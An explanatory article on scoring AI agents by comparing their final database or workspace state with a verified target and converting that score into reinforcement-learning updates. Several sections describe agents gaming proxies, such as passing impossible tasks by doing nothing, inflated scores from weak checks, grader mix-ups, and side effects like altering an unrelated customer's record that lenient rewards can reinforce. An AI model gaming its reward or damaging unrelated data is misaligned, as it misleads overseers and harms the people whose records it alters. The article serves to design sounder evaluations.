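# Measuring how close an agent's final state comes to a verified target state

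## The agent, its final state and the verified target

An AI agent is a language model that acts on software by calling tools, which are functions such as "look up this order" or "change this address" that a program runs on the model's behalf. Customer-service agents edit databases this way, coding agents edit files, and office agents edit documents and settings. Developers improve these agents with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training shifts the model toward the behaviour that scored well. A complete attempt is called a rollout, and its score is called the reward.

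A person or a second model can set an agent's reward by grading the transcript, but this costs money and allows mistakes. When the task's result is recorded in software, a program can instead compare the final state the agent left with the target state. Sierra's *Benchmarking AI agents*, which introduces the company's customer-service benchmark τ-bench, lists this among the benchmark's advantages because no human or model has to grade the result. The simplest comparison only checks whether the two states match, while finer ones also reward coming close. The choice of comparison affects how fast an agent learns and what it learns.

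### States and tool calls

The state of an environment is everything stored in it that a program can read, such as database rows, files and settings. The initial state is the state before the agent acts, the final state is the one it leaves, and the target state is the one it should have left.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to τ-bench, uses a transition function to describe how an agent's actions change the state. The function takes the current state and one action, and returns a new state and an observation. After a tool call, the caller receives the tool's output as the observation; after a message, the other party receives the message itself. Some tools only read from the database, such as those that return customer details, while others write to it. For example, `enable_roaming(customer_id, line_id)` in the telecom domain turns on roaming for one phone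 line. A message to the customer changes no database and only adds to the conversation log. The retail domain has 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and its agent has seven tools that write and six that read.

*ClawGym II* (Song, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as an instruction plus an initial workspace of files, repositories and running services. The agent works on the task over many turns and receives one reward for the whole rollout, based on the final workspace.

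For a fair comparison, every rollout must start from the same state, and only the agent may write to the environment during the run. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of office-software tasks, gives each run its own namespace in the database, so that any difference between the initial and final states comes from the agent. *Learning What to Change* (2026), which trains tutoring agents, starts eight rollouts per task from identical copies of the initial state. It takes a snapshot before the run, after every tool call and at the end. The intermediate snapshots record changes that the agent later overwrites, which the final state alone would not show.

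### An order change with five attempts

Suppose a shop's database has 1,000 fields. A customer with a pending order wants to send it to a new address, swap the lamp she chose for a cheaper one, and get the difference back on a gift card. Five fields in three rows must change. The agent attempts the task five times, in rollouts A to E.

| Field | Initial state | Target state | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
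| Order row: address | 12 Elm Street | 48 Oak Avenue | old | right | right | right | right |
| Order row: status | pending | modified | old | right | right | right | right |
| Item row: product | brass lamp | steel lamp | old | old | right | right | right |
| Payment row: refund amount | 0 | 15 | old | old | right | right | right |
| Payment row: refund method | none | gift card | old | old | wrong (credit card) | right | right |
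| Unrelated row: another customer's phone number | correct | unchanged | untouched | untouched | untouched | altered | untouched |
| Number of fields that differ from the target | 5 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The five differences between the initial state and the target are the required changes. The altered phone number in D is a side effect, a change the agent made that the target does not contain. C's wrong refund method is in a field that had to change, so it counts as a failed required change, not a side effect.

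C and D each differ from the target by one field, so counting fields scores them the same, but few shop owners would call them equally good. In C, the customer's money goes to the wrong place. In D, she gets everything she asked for, but someone else's record is now wrong. Whoever designs the reward has to decide which error is worse.

### Where verified targets come from

A verified target is a target state that a correct execution produced or that someone checked and found correct. A plausible guess at what the database should look like does not qualify. In practice, verified targets come from three sources.

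**Replay of a correct tool sequence.** *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) compares the database at the end of a conversation with an annotated goal state. According to *SpeechGym* (2026), the τ²-bench evaluator replays a correct ("gold") sequence of actions on a fresh copy of the environment and compares the resulting database with the agent's. The agent need not follow the gold sequence. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) notes that any path ending in the target state counts as correct. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) applies the same rule to 507 business cases, including retail returns. The agent may look things up in a different order or recover from a failed call, but a duplicate support ticket or a refund on the wrong item counts against it.

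With replay, faults in the environment affect both the expected and the actual state. Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, the documentation of a re-implementation of the benchmark, records that the original banking code lacked one table, so calls to a certain reporting tool silently stored nothing. Adding the table did not affect the scoring, because the same code builds both databases. While the table was missing, however, an agent that never filed the report would have ended in the same database state as one that did.

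Replay also proves only that the target is reachable, not that it matches what the customer asked for. Sierra's staff wrote the scenarios and goal states for τ-bench by hand and verified each task before including it, but Keren and colleagues cite later work that found dozens of invalid tasks. A revised version, τ-bench Verified, corrects them. Barres and colleagues automate part of the checking for their telecom tasks. They build each task from functions that create a problem (airplane mode is on), functions that solve it, and assertions about the final state. A program runs the problem and solution functions and confirms that every assertion holds at the end. It also confirms that the task stays unsolved until the last solution step, which rules out tasks that a partial solution would satisfy. Keren and colleagues add a trial run in which an agent gets the gold calls in shuffled order,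 with some arguments missing, and must recover the missing ones by talking to the simulated customer. If the agent reaches the target, the instructions probably contained enough information.

A model can find the target state by exploring a synthetic environment, so nobody has to know the solution in advance. In *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), one model plays a customer and another a consultant inside a generated database that rejects any write that breaks the business rules. The database's state at the end of their dialogue becomes the target, "obtained via execution rather than prediction". This method guarantees that the target is reachable and that no enforced rule forbids it. It is less certain that the written task calls for exactly that state, because the task description is written afterwards, from the dialogue.

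Records of past work, such as merged code changes and resolved support cases, already contain an end state, and companies hold many of them. A record counts as verified only if somebody checked the result, such as a reviewer who approved the merge or a customer who confirmed that the problem was gone. The clearest published examples come from code. *SWE-RL* (2025) scores a model's patch by its textual similarity to the recorded one, and *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares patches with a human-written one by wording or meaning.

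For code, running tests is often better than comparing the patch with the record. Developers can run the patch against the project's tests, both those that failed before the fix and those that already passed. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as the canonical training set-up, limited by the quality of the test suite. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) also ranks execution above similarity and recommends similarity only as an auxiliary signal. Resolved support cases seldom come with runnable tests, so evaluating them has to rely more on the stored record.

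Some systems don't use a real database. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026), a language model infers the current state from the tool calls, and a second model judges whether the last inferred state meets the expected state. This saves the labour of building an environment, but the final state is only an estimate, and an error in the estimate can look like an agent's error or hide one.

### The record and the work behind it

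A recorded outcome is evidence of good work. The refund row in the shop's database exists because an employee read the request, checked the policy and sent the money. An agent rewarded for the row may find a way to create it without taking those steps.

A proxy is something measurable that stands in for what one wants. For example, a final state that matches the target is a proxy for serving the customer properly. Goodhart behaviour, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, raises the measured score without bringing about what the score was meant to measure. It requires no intent to deceive, because training strengthens whatever scores well, including a shortcut that scores as well as doing the task properly.

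Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into vulnerable websites, could count failed attacks as successes. In one type of attack, the intruder uses a SLEEP command to make the database pause and infers information from the delay. The benchmark counted this attack as successful if a SLEEP clause appeared in the database log. Successful attacks leave that trace, but so does any query containing the word, even if the command never runs. The flaw inflated measured performance by 32.5%.

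Zhu and colleagues found a different weakness in the original τ-bench. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the correct final state is the initial state. These tasks make up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the retail set, and an agent that does nothing passes all of them. Rollout A would get full marks. The target and the comparison are both correct, but a match doesn't show whether the agent understood the rules. The team therefore separates outcome validity (a positive result means that the task succeeded) from task validity (success means that the agent has the ability in question). The impossible tasks lack task validity, whereas the log check in CVE-Bench lacked outcome validity.

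A verified target is still worth using, because the alternatives can be much worse. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited a scorer for data-collection tasks that did not check submissions against the true records. It graded the form of the submission and the agent's own report. An invented set of records scored 0.987, the same as the correct set, and an empty file with a tidy report scored 0.648. When the auditors compared submissions with the known correct records, the invented set scored 0 and the correct set scored 1.

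A state comparison misses anything that does not affect the state. Yao and colleagues therefore treat a matching database as necessary but not sufficient for success. *EnvFactory* (2026), which trains tool-using agents, also treats final database states as insufficient on their own to establish correctness, and adds a reward for the tool calls themselves. The τ²-bench evaluator can multiply the database score by scores from other checks, such as whether the agent told the customer a required confirmation number.

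Zhu and colleagues recommend three precautions for the comparison. The set of accepted targets should include every state that a successful agent could reach. The comparison should also cover parts of the environment unrelated to the task, because otherwise it would miss the damage D caused. Finally, the target should be complex enough that trivial changes are unlikely to produce it.

### Which properties of a distance matter

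Nearness to the target suggests a distance, and mathematics has a strict notion of one. A function d is a metric if it meets three conditions for all states x, y and z:

- d(x, y) is never negative, and it is zero exactly when x = y;
- d(x, y) = d(y, x), which is symmetry;
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), the triangle inequality: a detour is never shorter than the direct way.

Training needs a distance that is zero only at the target. If another state also has distance zero, it earns the top score, and the agent has no reason to move on from it. *AgentSkiller* (2026) deliberately relaxes this requirement. Its state check passes whenever the agent's changes contain all the gold changes, so harmless extra operations don't lower the score. On that check alone, D passes as well as E, despite D's altered phone number. *RC-GRPO* (2026) uses the strict version, with a state reward of 1 if the final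 state equals the gold state and 0 otherwise. The two states must be compared after canonicalization, which rewrites both into one standard form to remove irrelevant differences such as timestamps. If a task has several correct end states, the natural choice is the distance to the nearest one.

The distance measure does not need to be symmetric, because training only uses the distance from a final state to a fixed target. Symmetry can even be a drawback. Swapping the two states turns a refund that the agent wrongly issued into one that it failed to issue, so a symmetric measure has to penalize both errors equally. A shop may well want to penalize the wrongly issued refund more.

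The triangle inequality matters just as little. It fails, for example, if the distance is the square of the number of differing fields. The initial state differs from B's final state in 2 fields, B's final state differs from the target in 3, and the initial state differs from the target in 5. The distances through B's final state add up to 4 + 9 = 13, which is less than the direct distance of 25. Yet the rollouts score 25, 9, 1, 1 and 0, in the same order as before. Squaring does change the gaps between the scores, which can affect the training update.

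A proper metric may still not give a useful reward. The function that is 0 for equal states and 1 for all others satisfies every condition above, but it gives the same value to A, which did nothing, and C, which got four of the five fields right.

### Four families of measure

Exact match gives 1 if the final state agrees with the target after canonicalization and 0 otherwise, so only E scores 1. Field-wise partial credit counts the required changes the agent made correctly. It ranks C above B and B above A, but its plain form gives D and E the same score. Weighted and normalized state differences measure all remaining differences between the two states, including side effects. They weight some fields more heavily than others and divide by a reference quantity so that small and large tasks share a scale. Similarity scores use a fixed formula or a trained model to grade content that does not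 divide neatly into fields, such as free text, source files or screenshots.

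## Turning two states into a list of differences

A program that compares two states takes a snapshot of each, removes differences that don't matter, pairs the records that describe the same thing, and lists where the pairs disagree. Even exact match needs most of this work, because two correct executions rarely leave identical databases. They may generate different ticket numbers or finish at different times. Removing such differences is called canonicalization, and too little of it makes the comparison reject correct work, while too much makes it accept wrong work.

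### Taking the snapshots

The snapshot has to come from the environment, because an agent's own report of what it changed can be wrong. *STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 40 tasks on a computer with a real calendar, mailbox, reminders and notes, and a program scores the state the agent leaves. For comparison, the paper also tests a version of each task in which the agent only has to describe the changes in text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 59.78 with real state and 66.71 with text, and Qwen3.5-Plus scored 59.74 with real state and 64.57 with text.

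A few runs account for most of this gap. In 7 of the 80 pairs of model and task, the agent failed to execute the task in the real environment, and the text version scored 76.57 points higher on average. In another 13, a smaller mismatch between the real and described states gave the text version 14.05 more points on average. In three more, the text version scored slightly lower. These 23 pairs add up to about 711 points in favor of text, but the net difference across all 80 is only about 470, so the other 57 must have averaged roughly 4 points lower with text. Each model attempted each version only once, so part of the gap is probably chance. The text version is also a different task, since no calendar or mail program can fail in it.

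In one of the failed runs, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote a good briefing on a company's competitors, but it put the calendar entries into a file and the notes into a Markdown document, so nothing appeared in the user's calendar or notes app. A text-only check would have missed this failure. *Learning What to Change* reports a similar pattern for its tutoring agent before training. The teaching content passed in 169 of 180 trials, but 77 of those 169 failed the checks on state and workflow.

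The snapshot also has to be taken before the grader touches the database. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose reward function resets the database, replays the reference solution in it, and never restores the agent's version. The benchmark's own runner is unaffected because it uses the returned score and doesn't read the database again. But a separate program that scored the run afterwards read the reference solution's state and in effect compared the target with itself, so an agent that made no changes and only said goodbye passed. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), which studies AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, guards against this mix-up by keeping the original database connections before the grader runs.

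Finally, a comparison can't find a change that the snapshot doesn't record. To check that an environment rebuilds identically, Liang and colleagues record the path and content of every file, but only the names of reminders and the titles of notes, so their check would miss a reminder set for the wrong day. *MobileGym* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem in a simulated phone with 28 apps. Its snapshots record everything the agent can change and stay small by leaving out data it can't, such as public posts and products.

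### Removing differences that do not matter

When an agent opens a support ticket, the database assigns the ticket a number, which may differ between correct rollouts. The program can drop such numbers, as Zeng and colleagues do with automatically generated IDs and timestamps, or replace them with neutral labels such as "new ticket 1". Replacing them is safer if other rows refer to the ticket, because the program can give those references the same label and still check whether the ticket belongs to the right order. If the program drops both the number and the references, a ticket on the wrong order passes.

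Among identifiers, the comparison should ignore only those that the rollout generated. It should keep the number of an order that existed before the run, because otherwise it could accept a refund on somebody else's purchase. It should also ignore the time of the last edit, which is noise, but keep a delivery date or a meeting's start time, which is part of the task. *Agent-Diff* therefore explicitly lists the fields to ignore for each task.

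Developers can also prevent some of the noise. *AgentSkiller* sets the current time to a constant when it prepares certain tasks, so dates don't change between runs. Starting new identifiers from a fixed number also helps, unless two correct rollouts create the same records in different orders.

Text and numbers are harder, because the right amount of normalization depends on the field. Ignoring capitalization and trailing spaces is sensible for a street address but wrong for a password. *AgentSkiller* ignores case and allows a numerical error of 0.0001 when it compares tool-call arguments. That tolerance is harmless for a $15 refund but could hide a real difference in an exchange rate.

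Data types are easy to lose by accident. If the program converts every value to text before comparing, the number 15 and the text "15" become equal, although a report that adds up refunds may skip the text value. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, describes a case in which everything the user could see looked correct and the only error was the type of a stored field. Only a check that distinguished types caught it. *OfficePrism* calls this the most dangerous class of defect in deployment, because the user gets a clear success message and has no reason to look again.

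Order is the last common source of noise. Rows in a database table have no meaningful order, so the program can sort them. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* does this for each table, then computes a hash, a short fingerprint that almost certainly changes if any value does. Two rollouts can issue their commands in a different order, or update a row twice, and still end with the same rows, so their hashes match even though their raw logs differ. Sorting is wrong where order matters, as with the stops on a delivery route.

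Sometimes a better input format removes the need for normalization. Earlier mobile benchmarks often checked an agent's answer to a question by searching its text for the correct string. This can reject "34 degrees" when the key contains "34°C", and it can accept a rambling answer that mentions the right number. For tasks that ask a question, Wu and colleagues instead have the agent fill in a form with typed fields. A number field can hold 34 but not "33 or 34", and a hint next to it gives the expected format.

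Developers can test whether the comparison is too lenient by deliberately damaging a correct state. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) did this for every database engine in the study before the experiment began, and the comparison had to detect the damage. Developers can also test whether the comparison is too strict by giving it correct work done in an unusual way. Wu and colleagues had people carry out every benchmark task by hand and check that the program accepted valid alternative outcomes.

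### Pairing records that lack a shared key

Most rows in the final state are easy to pair with rows in the target state because they share a primary key, the field that uniquely identifies a row. New rows with generated keys have no such match, so the program has to pair them by content.

Suppose the shop stored each refund as a new row and owed the customer two refunds, $15 on a gift card for the lamp and $4 on a credit card for shipping. The agent creates the shipping refund correctly and then puts the lamp refund on the credit card. The program compares each created row with each expected row and counts the fields (amount, method and reason) that differ.

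| | Expected: $15, gift card, lamp | Expected: $4, credit card, shipping |
|---|---|---|
| Created first: $4, credit card, shipping | 3 | 0 |
| Created second: $15, credit card, lamp | 1 | 2 |

Pairing the rows in table order gives 3 + 2 = 5 errors. The other pairing gives 0 + 1 = 1 error, which better describes what went wrong.

Finding the pairing of created and expected rows with the smallest total difference is known as the assignment problem. Let c(i, j) be the number of fields in which created row i differs from expected row j. The program looks for the one-to-one pairing that minimizes the sum of c(i, j) over all paired rows, plus a fixed penalty for each unpaired row. Ten rows on each side allow 3,628,800 complete pairings, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all, in a number of steps that grows with the cube of the number of rows.

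If the program matches rows by minimizing the total number of differing fields, it can pair identical rows first without increasing that total. After most rollouts, this leaves only a handful of rows to match. References between new rows make the matching harder, because the number of differing fields between two tickets then depends on how the program paired the orders they refer to.

Pairing rows by content can also miss real differences. If two customers' phone numbers end up swapped and the program ignores the customer IDs, it finds both numbers and reports no difference. Rows that existed before the rollout should therefore keep their keys in the comparison.

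### Three ways to construct the difference

Once the records are paired, the program can compare the final state directly with the target. If no differences are allowed, this is a strict equality check. The comparison finds every error, but without the initial state it can't distinguish a failed required change, like C's, from a side effect, like D's.

A second construction starts from the initial state and makes two lists of changes, one for the agent and one for the reference solution. *AgentSkiller* compares these lists and passes a rollout if

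Δ_gold ⊆ Δ_agent,

where Δ_gold is the set of reference changes and Δ_agent the set of the agent's changes. The symbol ⊆ means that every element of the first set is also in the second. If the rule instead required the two sets to be equal, it would give the same verdict as comparing the final state with the target, since both start from the same place. The verdicts differ only because inclusion tolerates extra changes.

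For the lamp order, Δ_gold consists of the five required changes. D's set contains these five plus the altered phone number, so D passes under inclusion but fails under strict equality.

| Rollout | Strict equality | Inclusion | Changes outside the five required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | fails | fails (0 of 5 reference changes) | none |
| B | fails | fails (2 of 5) | none |
| C | fails | fails (4 of 5) | none |
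| D | fails | passes (5 of 5) | phone number |
| E | passes | passes (5 of 5) | none |

Checking only for inclusion doesn't penalize an agent for writing an extra log entry or saving a draft. But it treats a harmless log entry the same as a damaged customer record, and training may lead an agent to exploit that. *AgentSkiller* multiplies the inclusion score by others, including a check of the tool calls that allows additional calls only if they don't harm the state, so D could still fail that check.

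The rule fails completely when the correct response is to change nothing, as with a request to change a non-refundable ticket. Δ_gold is then empty, and because the empty set is a subset of every set, every agent passes, including one that cancels the ticket and deletes the customer's account.

How much the rule tolerates also depends on whether the program compares whole rows or single fields. If it compares whole rows, as *AgentSkiller* does, an extra edit to a required row makes that row wrong and the rollout fails, but the rollout still passes if the same edit is in an unrelated row. If it compares single fields, the rollout passes in both cases.

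Wu and colleagues use a third construction, which compares the final state with the initial one and reports every change outside the task's expected outcome. A separate check decides whether the agent reached the goal. This method requires only the goal and the changes that the task permits, not a complete target state. It reports D's phone number as an unexpected side effect.

Across nine agents, between 4.7% and 14.5% of runs had such side effects. Agents that solved more tasks didn't reliably have fewer side effects, so task success alone doesn't show which agents leave unrelated data untouched. Qwen3.6-Plus solved 45.7% of the tasks and had the highest rate of side effects, 14.5%, while UI-Venus-1.5-8B solved only 15.4% and had a rate of 7.7%. In training, side effects reduce the reward for a completed task, but not to zero.

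*Agent-Diff* applies a similar but stricter rule. Each task comes with assertions that describe the expected changes, such as one new row in the message table with a certain text. Every change must either match an assertion or affect only ignored fields. Any other change fails the task, so D would fail.

Reporting every change causes problems when the software makes changes of its own. In *Learning What to Change*, logging a learning event automatically updates fields in the student's profile. Reporting these updates would count correct behaviour as an error, but ignoring the fields would miss any direct edits the agent makes to them. The verifier therefore applies the system's update rules to the snapshots to compute what the profile should contain, and attributes any remaining differences to the agent.

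### Counting fields or counting rows

The same two states can yield lists of different lengths, depending on whether the list counts individual changes or rows. The lamp order, for example, requires five changes, but they affect only three rows. Some methods treat each table as a set of complete rows, without pairing them, and take the symmetric difference, which contains every row that appears in only one of the two sets. A wrong row then counts twice, because the correct version is missing and the wrong version is extra. Zeng and colleagues compute this count for each table and base their distance on it.

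| Rollout | Wrong fields | Wrong rows, paired by key | Rows in the symmetric difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ranking is the same in every column, but the gaps between scores differ. B corrected two of five fields, or 40%, but only one of three rows, or 33%. C corrected 80% of the fields and 67% of the rows. Counting by row gives no credit for a record that is almost right, which suits records whose fields only make sense together, such as the amount and currency of a payment.

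Dividing by two corrects the doubling only if every wrong row counts twice, which may not hold when a task requires a new row. Suppose again that a refund is its own row. An agent that never creates it leaves one row missing, for a distance of 1. An agent that creates it with the wrong method leaves one row missing and one extra, for a distance of 2. The first agent appears closer to the target although it did less. Matching the rows first and then counting wrong fields avoids this, provided that a missing row adds at least as much to the distance as a row with one wrong field.

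Counting fields is also partly arbitrary, because the result depends on the database's design. The shop stores an address in one field, but another shop might use four, for street, city, postcode and country. A wrong address there could count up to four times as much as a wrong product.

### Accidental fields in recorded targets

Replaying a fixed reference solution produces a fairly clean target, but a record of past work also contains traces of the person who did it. The employee who handled the lamp order may have typed "cust. called, wants cheaper lamp" into a notes field. The row may also contain the employee's ID, and perhaps a $5 coupon the employee added because the customer had waited a long time on the phone. A comparison that includes all these fields fails every agent that doesn't choose the same words.

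For each field that changed in the record, developers can ask whether a careful agent could have worked out the value from the request, the shop's rules and the data available to it. Such an agent could work out the new address but not the wording of the note. The coupon belongs in the target if the shop's rules provide for compensation after long waits. If it was a personal favour, it should be removed, and an agent that gives out coupons unprompted has caused a side effect.

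Repeating a setup or task helps to find irrelevant fields that nobody thought to exclude. Liang and colleagues build each environment twice from a clean state and compare the snapshots. Any field that differs between the two is noise, because no agent has acted yet. Developers can also have several people or agents complete the same task correctly, then compare the final states. Fields that differ among the correct results are candidates for removal, but someone should look at them first. If the lamp ships by courier in half the correct results and by post in the other half, the shipping method still matters, and the target should accept only those two values.

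A field with free wording can still be checked in part. The assertions in *Agent-Diff* can require a text to contain a certain string and can set the number of matching rows. For the shop, the program could require exactly one new note that mentions the steel lamp. In *Learning What to Change*, deterministic checks cover the required outcomes and the records that must stay unchanged. They leave the wording of a lesson open, and a language model grades its content separately.

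The scope of an exception matters as much as the field it covers. If the program ignores the notes field in every row, an agent can overwrite the notes on all the other orders without the program reporting a difference. Ignoring the field only in the lamp order's row leaves the employee's wording out of the comparison while still checking the rest of the table.

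## How a score on the final state becomes a training gradient

Comparing two states gives one number per rollout. Training must use that number to change the model's parameters, the billions of values that determine how likely the model is to produce each piece of text. The refund method is either the gift card or something else, so there is no way to change it slightly and calculate how the score responds. Policy gradient methods avoid this problem by treating each rollout's score as fixed and changing the rollout's probability.

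### From one score to a direction

Let π_θ(τ) be the probability that a model with parameters θ produces the rollout τ, and let R(τ) be the score of its final state. Training tries to raise the expected score,

J(θ) = Σ π_θ(τ) R(τ),

where the sum runs over all possible rollouts. The gradient ∇J is the direction in parameter space in which J rises fastest. A given rollout earns the same score whatever parameters produced it, so only the probabilities depend on θ:

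∇J = Σ R(τ) ∇π_θ(τ) = Σ π_θ(τ) R(τ) ∇log π_θ(τ).

The second step uses the rule ∇log π = ∇π / π to turn the sum into an average over the rollouts the model produces. A trainer can then estimate it by running a few rollouts and averaging R(τ) ∇log π_θ(τ). Here ∇log π_θ(τ) is the direction that makes rollout τ more likely, and the score R(τ) determines how far to move in that direction.

The probability of a rollout is a product of the probabilities of its tokens (the word pieces that the model writes) and of the environment's replies. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the replies drop out because they don't depend on θ once the agent's actions are fixed. What remains is

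∇log π_θ(τ) = Σ ∇log π_θ(a_t | h_t),

where a_t is the token at position t and h_t is everything the model had read or written before it. Every token in the rollout therefore shares one score. In rollout C, the call that saved the right address gets the same push as the call that chose the credit card. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, describe the same effect in mathematics, where a solution that slips in its last step is penalized for its good steps too. Rewards at every turn would divide the credit more finely, but a single score on the final state separates good calls from bad ones only through comparison with other rollouts.

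### Subtracting a baseline

If all scores lie between 0 and 1, the formula never pushes a rollout down. It raises the probability of everything with a positive score and relies on better rollouts rising more. Trainers therefore subtract a baseline b from the score. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged because

Σ π_θ(τ) b ∇log π_θ(τ) = b ∇ Σ π_θ(τ) = b ∇1 = 0.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the same derivation token by token. The advantage is the score minus the baseline, which may differ from task to task but must not depend on the action being evaluated. Training makes a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

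Some methods, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), train a second model, the critic, to predict the expected score, which serves as the baseline. An option that takes less compute is to run the same task G times and compare each rollout's score with the average of the other G − 1. This is called the leave-one-out baseline, or RLOO. Subtracting the average of the whole group, including the rollout itself, gives almost the same result. Liu and colleagues show that the two advantages differ only by a factor of (G − 1)/G, which is 4/5 for five rollouts. A slightly higher learning rate offsets this difference.

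Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, takes one more step. It divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores:

A_i = (R_i − μ) / σ, with μ = (1/G) Σ R_j and σ = √((1/G) Σ (R_j − μ)²).

The update then sums the gradients ∇log π_θ(τ_i), each weighted by its advantage A_i. Practical versions also limit how much one update can change the probabilities.

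If every rollout in the group has the same score, whether all failed or all succeeded, every R_i − μ is zero and so is the update. Since σ is also zero, programs add a small constant ε to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. A zero-variance group takes as much computing time as any other, and how often one occurs depends on the task's difficulty and the group's size.

For scores of 0 and 1, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the update in closed form. If k of G rollouts succeed, it equals

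σ × (average direction of the successes − average direction of the failures), with σ = √(k(G − k)) / G.

The whole update is thus multiplied by the standard deviation, even though GRPO divides by it when computing the advantage. The standard deviation is largest, at 0.5, when half the group succeeds.

### The five attempts at the order change

Suppose first that the group contains only rollouts A to D, as it might before the agent has ever completed the task. Let d be the number of fields that differ from the target. Exact match gives all four rollouts a score of 0. The score 1 − d/5 has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.33.

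| Rollout | d | Exact match | Advantage | 1 − d/5 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (did nothing) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.51 |
| B (address and status right) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.30 |
| C (refund to the wrong place) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | +0.90 |
| D (damaged another record) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | +0.90 |

With exact match, the agent learns nothing from these four attempts. Partial credit makes the behaviour in C and D more likely and the behaviour in A and B less likely. The agent can't yet learn which refund method is right, because C chose the credit card, D chose the gift card, and partial credit reinforces both equally.

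Adding E, the only rollout that reached the target, gives the exact-match scores a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and the partial-credit scores a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.36.

| Rollout | Exact match | Advantage | 1 − d/5 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −1.68 |
| B | 0 | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.56 |
| C | 0 | −0.5 | 0.8 | +0.56 |
| D | 0 | −0.5 | 0.8 | +0.56 |
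| E | 1 | +2 | 1 | +1.12 |

The two scores now push C and D in opposite directions. Exact match makes both less likely, penalizing them as much as A, which did nothing. Partial credit makes both more likely, although D altered another customer's phone number. It also now favors the gift card over the credit card, because the gift card appears in D and E, whose advantages add up to 1.68, while the credit card appears only in C. More troubling, the tokens that altered the phone number share D's advantage of +0.56, so this update makes that error more likely along with the correct work.

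How long this lasts depends on the rest of the group, since a rollout that scores 0.8 has a positive advantage only while the average is below 0.8. If the agent improves and a later group contains C, D and three copies of E, the average is 0.92, and C and D each get −1.22. Exact match gives the same advantages for that group, because when a group contains only two different scores, dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap between them. However, the agent may take a long time to reach that stage. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows for a simplified model that an output's effect on its own probability is proportional to its current probability times its advantage, so training can favor common half-right outputs over rare correct ones and stall.

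### When the scale of a distance matters

The shop's database has 1,000 fields, so a developer might divide by 1,000 instead of 5. Even A's score then looks almost perfect, but GRPO's advantages don't change.

| Rollout | 1 − d/5 | Minus the mean | 1 − d/1000 | Minus the mean | Advantage in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0.995 | −0.0025 | −1.51 |
| B | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.997 | −0.0005 | −0.30 |
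| C | 0.8 | +0.3 | 0.999 | +0.0015 | +0.90 |
| D | 0.8 | +0.3 | 0.999 | +0.0015 | +0.90 |

If a developer replaces each score R with aR + c, for any positive a and any c, the mean μ becomes aμ + c and the standard deviation σ becomes aσ. Subtracting the new mean removes c, and dividing by the new standard deviation then removes a. Without the division, a remains, and in this example it makes every deviation from the mean 200 times smaller.

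Multiplying a task's scores does not give the task more weight, because the same cancellation removes the multiplier. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) adapts rewards with a multiplier shared by all answers to a prompt, so it applies the multiplier after the division. Removing the division also preserves the multiplier.

The invariance holds approximately only while ε is small compared with the standard deviation of the scores. The scores 1 − d/1000 have a standard deviation of 0.0017, so an ε of 0.0001 reduces the advantages by about 6%. In a database with a million fields, the scores 1 − d/1,000,000 would have a standard deviation of 0.0000017, and the same ε would reduce the advantages to less than 2% of their size without ε.

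The division does not cancel changes to the relative spacing of the scores. Squaring the distance makes the score 1 − (d/5)², which gives A, B, C and D scores of 0, 0.64, 0.96 and 0.96. B's score now equals the mean, so its advantage rises from −0.30 to 0 and the agent no longer learns to avoid stopping after two fields.

A single outlier can do more harm. Suppose a fifth rollout joins A to D and wrecks 900 fields. With 1 − d/1000, it scores 0.1 and gets an advantage of −2.0, while the other four get advantages between +0.49 and +0.50. Training would then encourage doing nothing almost as strongly as getting four fields right. Dividing d by 5 instead gives the same advantages, because the relative gaps between scores stay the same. Setting negative values of 1 − d/5 to zero restores the differences among the other four, but then wrecking 900 fields gets the same score as doing nothing.

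With a single score and division by the standard deviation, then, only relative spacing matters. The scale matters again in three common set-ups.

The simplest option is a baseline without the division. Dividing the score by the number of fields then makes the same mistakes count 20 times less in a shop whose database has 1,000 fields than in one whose database has 50. The optimizer won't correct this. Adam, a widely used optimizer, divides each step by a running estimate of recent gradient sizes, which largely cancels a factor common to all tasks but not one that differs between them. Normalizing across the whole training batch, which Liu and colleagues describe as the usual practice in reinforcement learning, has the same limitation.

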